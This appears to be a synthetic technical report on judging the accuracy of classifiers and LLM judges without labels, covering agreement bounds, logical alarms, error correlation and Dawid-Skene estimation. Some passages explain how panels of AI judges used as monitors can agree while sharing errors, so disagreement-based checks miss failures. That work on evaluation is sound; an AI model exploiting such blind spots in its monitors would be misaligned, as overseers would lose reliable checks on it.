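# Detecting unreliable ensemble members without labels: what agreement can and cannot show

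## What agreement data contain and what counts as an unreliable member

Label-free evaluation means judging the accuracy of a group of models from their answers alone, without an answer key (a list of the correct answers). The members of the group may be classifiers, which sort items into a fixed set of labels, or language models that grade other models' work. Human raters raise the same problem, and this report calls them members too. The only evidence is how the members agree and disagree. If two members answer a yes-or-no item differently, exactly one of them is wrong, but if they give the same answer, both may be right or both may be wrong, and their agreement doesn't show which.

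The problem arose in medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often doctors err when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The same problem later arose with online workers paid to label data and with ensembles of trained classifiers. It matters now because language models check other language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes such models grading benchmarks, filtering training data and monitoring deployed systems. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports on panels of repeated judge runs that monitor a school AI product used by millions of teachers.

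### Ten items and three members

Suppose that members A, B and C answer ten yes-or-no items as follows.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

A and B each answered yes four times and no six times, and C answered yes eight times and no twice. The agreement rate between two members is the share of items on which they give the same answer. A and B differ only on items 5 and 7, so their agreement rate is 80%. C agrees with each of them on 60% of the items. The table of joint answer patterns shows how often each combination of three answers occurred.

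| A | B | C | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 3 |
| no | no | no | 2 |
| any other combination | | | 0 |

The answer counts and the agreement rates can both be calculated from this table. The table can't generally be recovered from them, because three counts and three agreement rates give only six numbers, while eight pattern counts with a known total leave seven free. The table omits the order of the items, which doesn't matter as long as the items are interchangeable. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from counts of this kind. N members choosing among R labels can produce R^N patterns. With two labels, that makes eight patterns for A, B and C, and 512 for a panel of nine judges, the size that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*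 (2026) examines.

An observer without labels has only the pattern counts. The members' stated confidence, or the correct answers to a few items, would be extra information.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives a real table of this kind, with the readings of three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. All three found nothing in 1,513 men and thickening in 34, and the other 145 men fall into the six mixed patterns. Readers 1 and 3 agree on 96% of the men, and reader 2 agrees with each of them on about 93%. An agreement rate means little without the counts of each answer, because when a finding is rare, as thickening is here, readers will often agree by chance. Two readers who each flagged a random 5% of the men, without looking at the X-rays, would agree on 90.5%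 of them.

### What it takes to fail

For a user, an ensemble member is unreliable if its accuracy falls below a stated requirement. The requirement can apply to all items together or to each label separately, and a member can meet the first but fail the second. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) compares two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers, with the votes of human experts on 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Graders could prefer either model's answer or call a tie. One grader matched the experts on 14 pairs and the other on 15, so both meet a 50% requirement overall. Both fail it when it applies to each label, because one matched only 25% of the experts' votes for one of the two models and the other matched only 14% of the experts' ties.

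This example uses an overall requirement of 80% for A, B and C. Their answers are consistent with all 1,024 possible keys to the ten items, and four of those keys are enough to show why this matters.

| Assumed key | A | B | C | Members below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority answer on every item | 90% | 90% | 70% | C |
| The same, but with yes on item 9 | 80% | 80% | 80% | none |
| C's answers | 60% | 60% | 100% | A and B |
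| The opposite of the majority answer | 10% | 10% | 30% | all three |

Whether any member is failing, which one it is, and how badly it fails are separate questions, and their answers depend on the answer key. Changing the label on item 9 is enough to change whether any member fails. C is the only member that fails under the majority key, but the only one that passes when its own answers are the key. Its accuracy ranges from 30% to 100% across the four rows.

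A method can answer one of these questions without answering the others. An alarm is a rule that reports when at least one member misses the requirement. It need not identify that member, and Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the consistency alarm cannot, because the failing member may change from one possible key to the next. A ranking identifies the worst member, but in a good group even that member may comfortably meet the requirement. Only an accuracy estimate for each member answers all three questions, and it requires the most from the data.

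### Guessers, biased members and reversed ones

Low accuracy has different causes, which call for different remedies. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) describes each annotator by the share of true yes items they mark yes and the share of true no items they mark no.

A random guesser's two shares add up to 1. For example, a member that answers yes 80% of the time regardless of the item has shares of 80% and 20%, and its answers carry no information. A member with a fixed bias responds to the item but leans towards one answer. C is an example under the majority key, since it gets all five yes items right but only two of the five no items. A systematically wrong member has shares that add up to less than 1, such as 10% and 10%. Reversing this member's answers makes it right 90% of the time, so it is useful once somebody notices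 the problem. Raykar and Yu therefore score annotators by subtracting 1 from the sum of the shares and squaring the result, which gives a guesser 0 and gives both a perfect annotator and a perfectly reversed one 1.

Overall accuracy doesn't reliably distinguish these cases because it depends on the mix of items. If C is still right on 100% of the true yes items and 40% of the true no items, it scores 70% on a balanced test, 94% on a test where nine items in ten are truly yes, and 46% where only one in ten is. It would meet an 80% accuracy requirement on only the second of these tests. Even the guesser above reaches 74% when nine items in ten are truly yes.

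Bias also makes disagreement harder to interpret. Walter and Irwig note that the observers who agree least often with the majority are not necessarily less accurate, since they may be applying different criteria. In their X-ray data, reader 2 flagged 116 men, while the other two readers flagged 88 and 85.

### Reliability, independence and correlation

For items with two possible labels, Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, define a member's reliability θ as twice its accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 90% gives θ = 0.8, guessing gives 0, and a member that is always wrong has θ = −1. Their model assumes that both labels are equally common and that a member is equally accurate on each. Where accuracy differs between labels, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, use balanced accuracy,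 the average of a member's accuracies on the two labels. C's balanced accuracy under the majority key is 70%, which corresponds to θ = 0.4.

Members' individual error rates do not determine how often they err together. Two members make independent errors if, given the true label, learning that one is wrong does not change the probability that the other is wrong. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two members with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong on as many as 5% if they are not.

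The error correlation ρ measures where a pair stands. It is the ordinary correlation between two indicators that equal 1 when the member is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two members have error rates of 10% and 5%, a ρ of 0.3 raises the share of items with joint errors from 0.5% to about 2.5%. On a two-way item, a joint error is always a shared error, where both members give the same wrong answer, because there is only one wrong answer.

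Members' errors have to be independent within each label, which is a different condition from ρ = 0 over the whole test. If two members have C's bias, each is never wrong on yes items and is wrong on 60% of no items. If their errors are also independent within each label, then on a balanced test each errs on 30% of items and they err together on 18%, twice the 9% expected if their errors were independent over the whole test. This gives a correlation of 0.43 over the whole test, all of it due to their shared bias towards yes. Gorbett and colleagues compute ρ over false claims only, so their ρ does not mix labels.

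Agreement rates depend on both kinds of quantity at once. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, write the agreement rate of two members as

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂,

where e₁₂ is the share of items on which both are wrong. Under the majority key, A and B each err once and never together, so the formula gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.8. Put yes on item 9 instead, and each errs twice, once together: 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The agreement rate has not moved, yet the error correlation has gone from −0.11 to 0.375. With three members and two answers, the majority key can never show two members wrong on the same item, so anyone who treats the majority as the truth has assumed shared errors away.

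Whether more items would help depends on whether the quantity is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed answers determines it, so unlimited unlabelled data would reveal it. Bonald and Combes describe a case where reliability is not identifiable even though errors are independent. If all but two members are guessing, the answers depend on those two members' reliabilities only through their product. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 produce an agreement rate of 66%, and so do reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.5. A million more items would give a very precise estimate of the agreement rate but would not help distinguish between the two pairs.

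### The label swap

One ambiguity survives however many members there are. Here are the majority key for the ten items and its opposite.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority key | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Opposite key | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Replacing the majority key with the opposite key, a label swap, turns every accuracy p into 1 − p but leaves every answer in the first table unchanged. A and B drop from 90% to 10%, and C drops from 70% to 30%. A and B still agree on eight items, though they are now wrong on all eight instead of right, and the formula for the agreement rate again gives 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1.6 = 0.8. The reliabilities change sign, from 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 to −0.8, −0.8 and −0.4. Assuming independent errors doesn't show which key is correct either,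 because the agreement between two members then depends on the product of their reliabilities, which stays the same when both change sign. For questions with three possible answers, there are six ways to relabel the key instead of two, and Corrada-Emmanuel observes that decisions alone cannot single out any one label.

Some assumption has to come from outside the data, even in the best case. Platanios and colleagues assume that every member beats chance, which they call very reasonable. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most members do. Bonald and Combes assume only that the average reliability is positive. When the members are competent, all three assumptions lead to the same answer key.

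Assuming that the average reliability is positive and assuming that most members beat chance lead to different signs when a test contains many trick questions, or when one member is much better than the rest. Suppose the true reliabilities are 0.9, −0.2 and −0.2. The average is positive, so Bonald and Combes's condition gives the right signs. But two of the three members do worse than chance, so the assumption that most members beat chance gives −0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and a member that is right 95% of the time appears to be wrong 95% of the time. If the true values are instead −0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is negative and the positive-average condition gives the wrong signs. Neither set of values meets the requirement that every member beat chance.

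## What disagreement proves without any assumptions

When two members disagree on an item, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the items, their error rates add up to at least d, so at least one of them has an error rate of d/2 or more. This is true for any number of possible answers and any correlation between the members' errors. In the ten-item example, A and C disagree on four items, so they make at least four errors between them, and at least one of them makes two or more.

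On two-way items, the agreement formula rearranges to e₁ + e₂ = d + 2e₁₂, so this bound falls short by twice the share of items on which both members are wrong. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) credits Lacasse and colleagues with the same split for a whole panel, where the average error is half the average disagreement plus the average joint error. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the disagreement, as *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) points out, but the joint error needs labels. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) state the bound as a limit on disagreement, which for two training runs of the same network can be anything from zero to twice their error rate. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, give the extreme case of a learning algorithm that always produces the same constant answer, so that two models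 from it never disagree, however often they are wrong.

A judge and a jury who hear the same case are also two members without an answer key. The Innocence Project's *Study: Juries often get it wrong* describes research by the statistician Bruce Spencer on 271 Illinois cases in which judges wrote down their own verdicts while the jury deliberated. The verdicts matched in 77% of cases, so the two error rates add up to at least 23%. The judges might have made all the errors, so the 23% alone doesn't set a minimum for the jury's error rate. Spencer assumed that judges are at least as likely to be right as juries, which means the jury's error rate is at least 11.5%.

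The Innocence Project reports a slightly lower limit of 87%. This follows from the 77% agreement rate if we also assume that judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently. Madani and colleagues derive the same formula as a lower bound for two models trained by the same algorithm on independent samples. The models' average error is at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, which is 13.3% when the disagreement rate d is 23%. Even this much stronger assumption raises the lower bound on error by less than two percentage points.

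With more than two members, the quantity to look at is the largest bloc of identical answers on each item. Only one bloc can be right, so if the largest has m of the N members, at least N − m members are wrong. Averaging over the items gives

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N ≥ N − (average size of the largest bloc).

A, B and C agree on five of ten items and split two to one on the other five. The largest bloc averages 2.5 of the three members, so their error rates add up to at least 0.5, or at least five errors across the ten items. One member must therefore have at least two errors, so no answer key can put all three above 80%. Similarly, when a panel of nine judges splits five to four, at least four of them are wrong, whichever side is right.

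The majority key attains this bound, so no other key gives the group fewer total errors. But it may not be the best key for the weakest member. It leaves C at 70%, while changing item 9 to yes adds one error to the total and brings all three members to 80%. To find out whether every member could meet a requirement, an observer has to search through the possible keys.

### How a logical alarm works

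*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns this search into a procedure. It requires every member to be right on more than half of the true yes items and more than half of the true no items. Only the number of true yes items matters, so the procedure doesn't go through the keys one at a time. For A and C it runs as follows.

1. Count each member's answers, which gives four yeses for A and eight for C.
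2. Assume a number of true yes items, such as five out of ten.
3. List the evaluations that fit, meaning the possible numbers of correct yes and correct no answers. A member's correct yeses minus its correct nos must equal its yes answers minus the number of true no items. For A the difference is −1, so its correct yeses and nos could be 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and so on up to 4 and 5. For C the difference is 3, which allows only 3 and 0, 4 and 1, or 5 and 2.
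4. Check whether every member can meet the requirement. C can't, because it gets at most two of the five no items right.
5. Repeat this for every possible number of true yes items, from zero to ten. If some member must fail every time, sound the alarm.

The alarm does not go off here, because one case such as the following is enough to prevent it. If seven items are truly yes, A can be right on four of them and on all three no items, while C can be right on all seven yes items and on two of the no items.

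The counts rule out most evaluations, but not a perfect score or a score of zero. A ten-item test allows 286 evaluations of a single member, and A's counts leave 35 of them. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) gives a 1,000-item example in which the counts cut about 168 million evaluations to roughly a quarter of a million. A's 35 remaining evaluations still include one in which it is right on every item and one in which it is wrong on every item. Corrada-Emmanuel explains that the counts give information about the difference between the number of correct yeses and the number of correct nos, while a member's overall score is their sum.

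The alarm uses no probabilities and has no settings to tune apart from the requirement. It gives no false alarms as long as the items have correct answers. An alarm proves only that no answer key lets every member meet the requirement, possibly because the questions have no right answers. Corrada-Emmanuel raises this possibility about MT-Bench, the source of the 25 graded pairs in the earlier example, where human experts agree with each other only about 80% of the time. The proposed remedy is for anyone who builds an answer key from disagreeing experts to also report the highest accuracy that all the experts could have had on every label.

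### How far apart the counts must be

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues let an alarm's users decide how much disagreement should set it off. For label counts alone, a short calculation shows how much is needed. Suppose the test has Q items, of which Q_ℓ have true label ℓ, and a member gave that label r_ℓ times. The member can be right on at most min(Q_ℓ, r_ℓ) of the items with true label ℓ. It can reach this limit on every label at once if its surplus answers fall on items whose true label it gave too seldom.

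The member that gave label ℓ least often therefore sets the limit for the group. Call its count m_ℓ. Every member can reach an accuracy of x on label ℓ only if Q_ℓ is no larger than m_ℓ/x. Since the Q_ℓ add up to Q,

x ≤ (sum of m_ℓ over all labels) / Q.

A key that divides the items in proportion to the m_ℓ reaches this limit, up to rounding. For A, B and C, the smallest yes count is 4 and the smallest no count is 2, which gives a limit of 60%. Ten items can't be divided in exactly this proportion, so the best possible key, with seven yes items and three no items, allows 57%.

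Corrada-Emmanuel found by plotting the possibilities that an alarm can't work for one label alone, and the derivation also explains why. If the answer key has hardly any items of that label, every ensemble member can meet the requirement on it. The alarm depends on another label becoming more common when one becomes rarer.

With two labels, the limit is 1 − (highest yes count − lowest yes count)/Q. At a 50% requirement, two members' yes counts must therefore differ by more than half the number of test items, give or take one. A third member whose count lies between theirs doesn't change the limit.

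The 2024 paper tests this on real models. Three language models, Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, graded 281 arithmetic answers from a fourth model, PaLM 2, as correct or incorrect. Because the true labels are known, they show what the alarm caught and missed.

| Claude | Mistral | GPT-4 | Truly incorrect answers | Truly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | 12 | 0 |
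| incorrect | correct | incorrect | 113 | 8 |
| correct | incorrect | incorrect | 14 | 0 |
| correct | correct | incorrect | 72 | 15 |
| correct | incorrect | correct | 0 | 1 |
| incorrect | correct | correct | 11 | 2 |
| correct | correct | correct | 15 | 18 |

Claude marked 146 answers incorrect, Mistral 27 and GPT-4 234. Claude's count differs from Mistral's by 119 and from GPT-4's by 88, both less than half the test (140.5 answers). Mistral's and GPT-4's counts differ by 207, and Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues found that the alarm sounds only for this pair. It would sound for this pair at any requirement above about 26%.

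Both members of that pair do fail. Mistral caught only 26 of PaLM 2's 237 incorrect answers, or 11%, and GPT-4 recognised only 21 of the 44 correct ones, or 48%. Claude passes, having identified 57% of the incorrect answers and 77% of the correct ones. But the alarm does not go off when Claude is paired with Mistral, even though Mistral fails.

The bloc bound is also well below the true number of errors here. The three models split on 236 answers, so at least 236 of their 843 verdicts (28%) must be wrong. In fact, 372 (44%) were wrong. The bound misses 91 errors because it counts one error per split item, and on 91 of those items two models were wrong. It misses another 45 because all three models were wrong together on 15 items.

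### What joint answers add

Label counts don't show whether two members gave the same answer to the same item. For example, two members could each say yes to half the items and never agree. Their counts would be identical, so the count alarm could never sound. But at most one of them is right on any item, so they can't both have more than 50% accuracy on the true yes items. Corrada-Emmanuel uses a similar case to argue for an alarm based on joint answers.

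To build this alarm, the observer groups the items by the combination of answers they received, such as "a" from one member and "b" from the other, and considers every way of dividing each group among the true labels. The evaluations that fit are always a subset of those that the label counts allow, so the joint alarm sounds whenever the count alarm does, and sometimes when the count alarm doesn't. Here is an example with 100 items.

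| | Second member: a | Second member: b |
|---|---|---|
| First member: a | 20 | 50 |
| First member: b | 10 | 20 |

The first member labeled 70 items "a" and the second labeled 30. The difference of 40 is less than half of the 100 test items, so the count alarm does not go off. These counts are consistent with a test that has 50 items of each label, where the first member is right on all the a items and 30 of the b items, and the second is right on 30 of the a items and all the b items. Each member would then be at least 60% accurate on both labels. But both would also have labeled the same 30 items "a", and they did so on only 20.

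At a 50% requirement, the joint alarm sounds when the counts of the two kinds of disagreement differ by at least the total number of agreements. To meet the requirement, each member must have more right answers than wrong ones among the true a items. Each disagreement on these items gives one member a right answer and the other a wrong one, so only the items on which both said "a" help both members. Among the true a items, the two counts must therefore differ by less than the number of agreed "a" answers, or the member with fewer right answers falls to 50% or below. The same holds for the true b items and the agreed "b" answers. Adding the two conditions gives the limit for all items together.

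The joint alarm therefore sounds, up to rounding, when the counts of the two kinds of disagreement differ by at least the number of agreements. In the example, the difference is 50 − 10 = 40 and the number of agreements is 20 + 20 = 40, so the alarm sounds. The case is borderline because a key with 40 a items and 60 b items leaves each member at exactly 50% on its weaker label, and no key leaves both above 50%.

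The difference between the two kinds of disagreement always equals the difference between the two members' "a" counts, which is also 40 here. Both alarms use this number, but the count alarm compares it with half the number of test items and the joint alarm with the number of agreements. Joint answers therefore help only when the members agree on less than half the items. If they agree on clearly more than half, neither alarm can sound at a 50% requirement. Claude and Mistral agreed on 132 of the 281 answers, and their counts differ by 119, so even the joint alarm narrowly misses Mistral's failure.

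A 50% requirement is thus far too low for members that usually agree. Stricter requirements make the alarms more sensitive, and if members must be perfect, a single disagreement triggers an alarm. If the requirement applies to overall accuracy, the elementary bound is enough for a pair. Two members that both reach 90% accuracy can disagree on at most 20% of the items.

### The 25-item example, corrected

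Corrada-Emmanuel's main demonstration of the alarm uses those 25 pairs from MT-Bench. The two graders' joint counts are as follows, where a and b show which of the two models a grader preferred.

| | GPT-4: a | GPT-4: b | GPT-4: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: a | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Researchers: b | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Researchers: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The researchers therefore gave 5 a's, 10 b's and 10 ties, and GPT-4 gave 4 a's, 18 b's and 3 ties. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts* wrongly reports that an alarm based on these label counts sounds at any requirement above 46%, and *No-Knowledge Alarms* wrongly reports that it sounds at 50%.

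One possible answer key is enough to show this. If GPT-4's answers are the key, GPT-4 is right on everything, and the researchers are right on 3 of the 4 a's, 10 of the 18 b's and all 3 ties. Their lowest accuracy on any label is 56%, so both graders pass the 50% threshold and the alarm must not go off.

The formula for label counts gives the correct threshold. The smallest counts, 4, 10 and 3, add up to 17 of the 25 items, or 68%. With whole items, the best key has 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties, which allows two thirds. The item-by-item list in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts* differs slightly from the published counts and gives 5 a's, 18 b's and 2 ties for GPT-4, but the sum is still 17 and the best whole-item key still allows two thirds.

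Joint answers don't lower this threshold. Suppose the key matches the graders on the 16 pairs where they agree. On the other nine, suppose the correct answer is a for three (the two that the researchers gave to a and GPT-4 to b, and the one that GPT-4 gave to a), a tie for one and b for five. The researchers are then right on 5 of 6 a's, 10 of 15 b's and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 is right on 4 of 6 a's, all 15 b's and 3 of 4 ties. Both are right on at least two thirds of each category, so the alarm still sounds only at requirements above two thirds.

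*No-Knowledge Alarms* illustrates its claim with an answer key of 8 a's, 9 b's and 8 ties. Under that key, GPT-4 must fail a 50% requirement on ties, because it called only three ties and so can be right on at most three of the eight. But the key is one of 351 possible ways to divide the 25 items among the three labels, and the alarm goes off only if every one of them implies a failure. Both graders actually fail a 50% requirement on one label, so the example shows a failure that the alarm misses.

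### What agreement hides

If every member gives the same answer to every item, the answer key could match those answers, giving every member a perfect score. No requirement can then set off an alarm, even if the answers are wrong. When members agree on only some items, those items cannot help set off an alarm, because the agreed answers could all be correct. Claude, Mistral and GPT-4 gave unanimous verdicts on 45 of PaLM 2's answers and were wrong on 15, each time by accepting an incorrect answer.

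In a related result, *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that the same observations fit every accuracy from 1 − g to g, where g depends only on the observations. If an accuracy of 90% fits them, so does every accuracy down to 10%.

Numerical scores have the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus the judge's own error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For instance, if every judge overrates long responses, the scores look the same as if long responses were better.

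For J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and who share any constant offset, Afrin and Shihab derive

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

error variance of the average score = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Nine judges with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9 have an expected disagreement of 0.089, and so do nine judges with σ² = 0.1 and ρ = 0. But the error variance of the average is 0.91 for the first panel and 0.011 for the second, about eighty times smaller. An observer who sees only the disagreement can't tell an accurate panel from one whose members make the same large errors.

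Consistent errors are also common in practice. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports, along with three altered versions of each, such as paraphrases or versions with reordered options. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% occurred where the model's answers were highly consistent across versions, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. The two models also shared such errors on 159 of 4,264 common items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

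Consistent answers were still wrong less often than inconsistent ones in this study (5.8% compared with 34%). Consistency is therefore a reason for more confidence, but the size of the effect came from labelled data, not from logic alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring it on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field.

Adding members doesn't help to identify the unreliable one either, because any member's answers could still be the correct answer key. If eight judges agree and a ninth disagrees with them on every item, the ninth may be the only one that is right. A little outside information can change this. If we knew that 237 of PaLM 2's answers were incorrect, Mistral's 27 "incorrect" marks would prove that it caught at most 11% of them, even without the other two models' marks.

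The last limit concerns shared error. Two members can't give the same wrong answer more often than they agree, so their agreement rate is an upper limit on shared error. The answers alone can't support a lower one, because there is always a possible answer key under which every agreed answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. In their version, a shared error occurs when both members accept the false claim. The rate of shared error is at least the share of pairs in which both members accept both claims, since one of the claims must be false, and at most the share in which both accept at least one claim in common.

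In their experiments, the median upper limit for the models' direct answers was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while the true rate of shared error was between 2% and 33%. Without labels, the answers cannot rule out that every claim both members accepted in consistent pairs was false.

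## Estimating each member's accuracy when errors are independent

Agreement data are far more informative if the members' errors are independent. Three members are then enough to estimate each one's accuracy.

### Three agreement rates, three accuracies

Suppose that each member is as accurate on true yes items as on true no items. A member with reliability θ is then right with probability (1 + θ)/2. If members i and j make independent errors, they are both right with probability (1 + θᵢ)(1 + θⱼ)/4 and both wrong with probability (1 − θᵢ)(1 − θⱼ)/4. They agree in both cases, so their agreement rate is

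aᵢⱼ = (1 + θᵢθⱼ)/2.

An observer can calculate Cᵢⱼ = 2aᵢⱼ − 1, which equals θᵢθⱼ. One pair gives only this product, but a third member k supplies two more. Multiplying Cᵢₖ by Cⱼₖ gives θᵢθⱼθₖ², and dividing by Cᵢⱼ leaves

θₖ² = CᵢₖCⱼₖ/Cᵢⱼ.

Take three members with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Pair | Agreement rate | C |
|---|---|---|
| 90% member and 80% member | 74% | 0.48 |
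| 90% member and 60% member | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80% member and 60% member | 56% | 0.12 |

The observer can calculate the weak member's squared reliability from the agreement rates alone, as 0.16 × 0.12/0.48 = 0.04. Its reliability is therefore 0.2 and its accuracy 60%. The same calculation gives squared reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.36 for the other two members, so their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The weak member's low agreement rates would not by themselves show that it is weak, because a good member also agrees little with two poor partners. The 74% agreement between the partners rules out that explanation.

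The formula gives θ², so it doesn't determine the sign of θ. The signs of the C values resolve most of this ambiguity. If the third member were right 40% of the time instead of 60%, it would agree with the others on 42% and 44% of the items. Both of its C values would be negative, so the observer would know that its θ has the opposite sign from the other two. Only the label swap would remain unresolved. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits a similar model to the verdicts of language-model judges, resolves it by choosing the version that agrees better with the majority vote.

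The derivation doesn't use the proportion of items whose true label is yes, so it also holds for unbalanced tests, as long as each member is equally accurate on both labels.

### Members that lean towards one answer

Members that favour one answer need a different measure of agreement. Code yes as 1 and no as −1. The covariance of two members' answers is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is zero when the answers are unrelated, however often each member says yes. If errors are independent within each label, the covariance of members i and j is

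(1 − b²)θᵢθⱼ,

where b is the share of true yes items minus the share of true no items, and θ is now twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The three-member formula works as before with covariances in place of the C values, and it gives v = √(1 − b²) × θ for each member. The factor √(1 − b²) is the same for everyone. An observer can therefore rank the members by balanced accuracy without knowing how common each label is.

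Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show how to find b as well. They take each member's deviation from its own average answer, multiply the three deviations on each item, and average over the items. For members with independent errors, this average equals −2b(1 − b²)θ₁θ₂θ₃. Dividing it by v₁v₂v₃ leaves a number α that depends only on b, and b = −α/√(4 + α²). If μ is a member's average answer, then

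share of true yes items it gets right = ½(1 + μ + v√((1 − b)/(1 + b)))

share of true no items it gets right = ½(1 − μ + v√((1 + b)/(1 − b))).

In the ten-item example from the first section, the simple formula assumes, unlike the full calculation, that C is equally accurate on both labels.

| Member | Accuracy, simple formula | True yes items right | True no items right | Accuracy, full calculation |
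|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 75% | 100% | 87% |
| B | 89% | 75% | 100% | 87% |
| C | 63% | 100% | 43% | 73% |

The full calculation gives 8/15, or 53%, as the share of items whose true label is yes, and its values reproduce every pattern count exactly. For example, the probability that all three members output yes is 8/15 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.3, which matches the three items out of ten where they did. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) proves that only two solutions can fit three members with independent errors, and that each is the label swap of the other.

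The estimates can fit the data exactly and still be wrong. A share of 8/15 would mean that 5⅓ of the ten items have a true answer of yes, which is impossible. Even members whose errors are independent in the long run will show some correlation on a short test, and that correlation distorts the estimates.

Sometimes no solution exists. Claude and Mistral, two of the three models that graded PaLM 2's arithmetic, both marked the same 12 of the 281 answers incorrect. If their marks were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 14, so their covariance is negative. Each model's covariance with GPT-4 is positive. No set of reliabilities can produce one negative and two positive covariances, and the formula leads to the square root of a negative number. This failure shows that the test can't support accuracy estimates for these three graders. It doesn't prove that their errors were dependent, because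 the shortfall of two answers is small enough to be chance.

With more than two possible answers, each member has a table of rates, one for each combination of true label and given answer. Jaffe and colleagues reduce the problem to two-way questions by setting one label against all the others. Repeating this for every label gives each label's frequency and the share of its items that each member gets right, which is enough to calculate overall accuracy. They also prove that the averages and covariances from these splits generally aren't enough to determine which wrong answers a member gives. Determining that requires the joint answers of three members at a time.

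The reduction also requires more than independent errors within each label. Suppose the labels are a, b and c, and two members often mistake b for a but rarely mistake c for a. Even if their errors are independent within each label, their false a's will tend to fall on the same items, the b items.

### Dawid and Skene's alternation

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method handles any number of members and labels. It alternates between two steps that are each easy given the other's result, scoring the members against an estimated answer key and working out the most likely key from those scores.

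1. Guess the answer key, usually by taking the majority answer on each item.
2. Score each member against this guess, separately for each label, and note how common each label is.
3. Use the scores to calculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Treat these probabilities as the new guess, so that an item with an 11% chance of being yes counts as 0.11 of a yes item. Return to step 2 and stop when the numbers no longer change.

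In step 3, more accurate members' votes count for more. A member with accuracy p on both labels has a vote weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). In the earlier example, the weights are 2.20 for the 90% member, 1.39 for the 80% member and 0.41 for the 60% member. The 90% member outweighs the other two combined, so on a balanced test its answer is the best guess on every item, even when both of the others disagree with it.

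Scored against the majority key on the ten items, A and B get 80% on true yes items and 100% on true no items, while C gets 100% and 40%. Step 3 then gives items 2, 6 and 9, where only C answered yes, a 6% chance of being truly yes. This chance rises to 11% over later rounds, and the members' scores settle at the values in the table above.

The result depends on the starting point. Suppose the first guess is C's answers instead of the majority's. C's estimated accuracy is then 100% on both labels, while A and B are each estimated at 50% on true yes items. Because C is estimated never to err, the other members' votes cannot overrule it, and step 3 returns C's answers again. The procedure stops immediately and flags A and B as unreliable.

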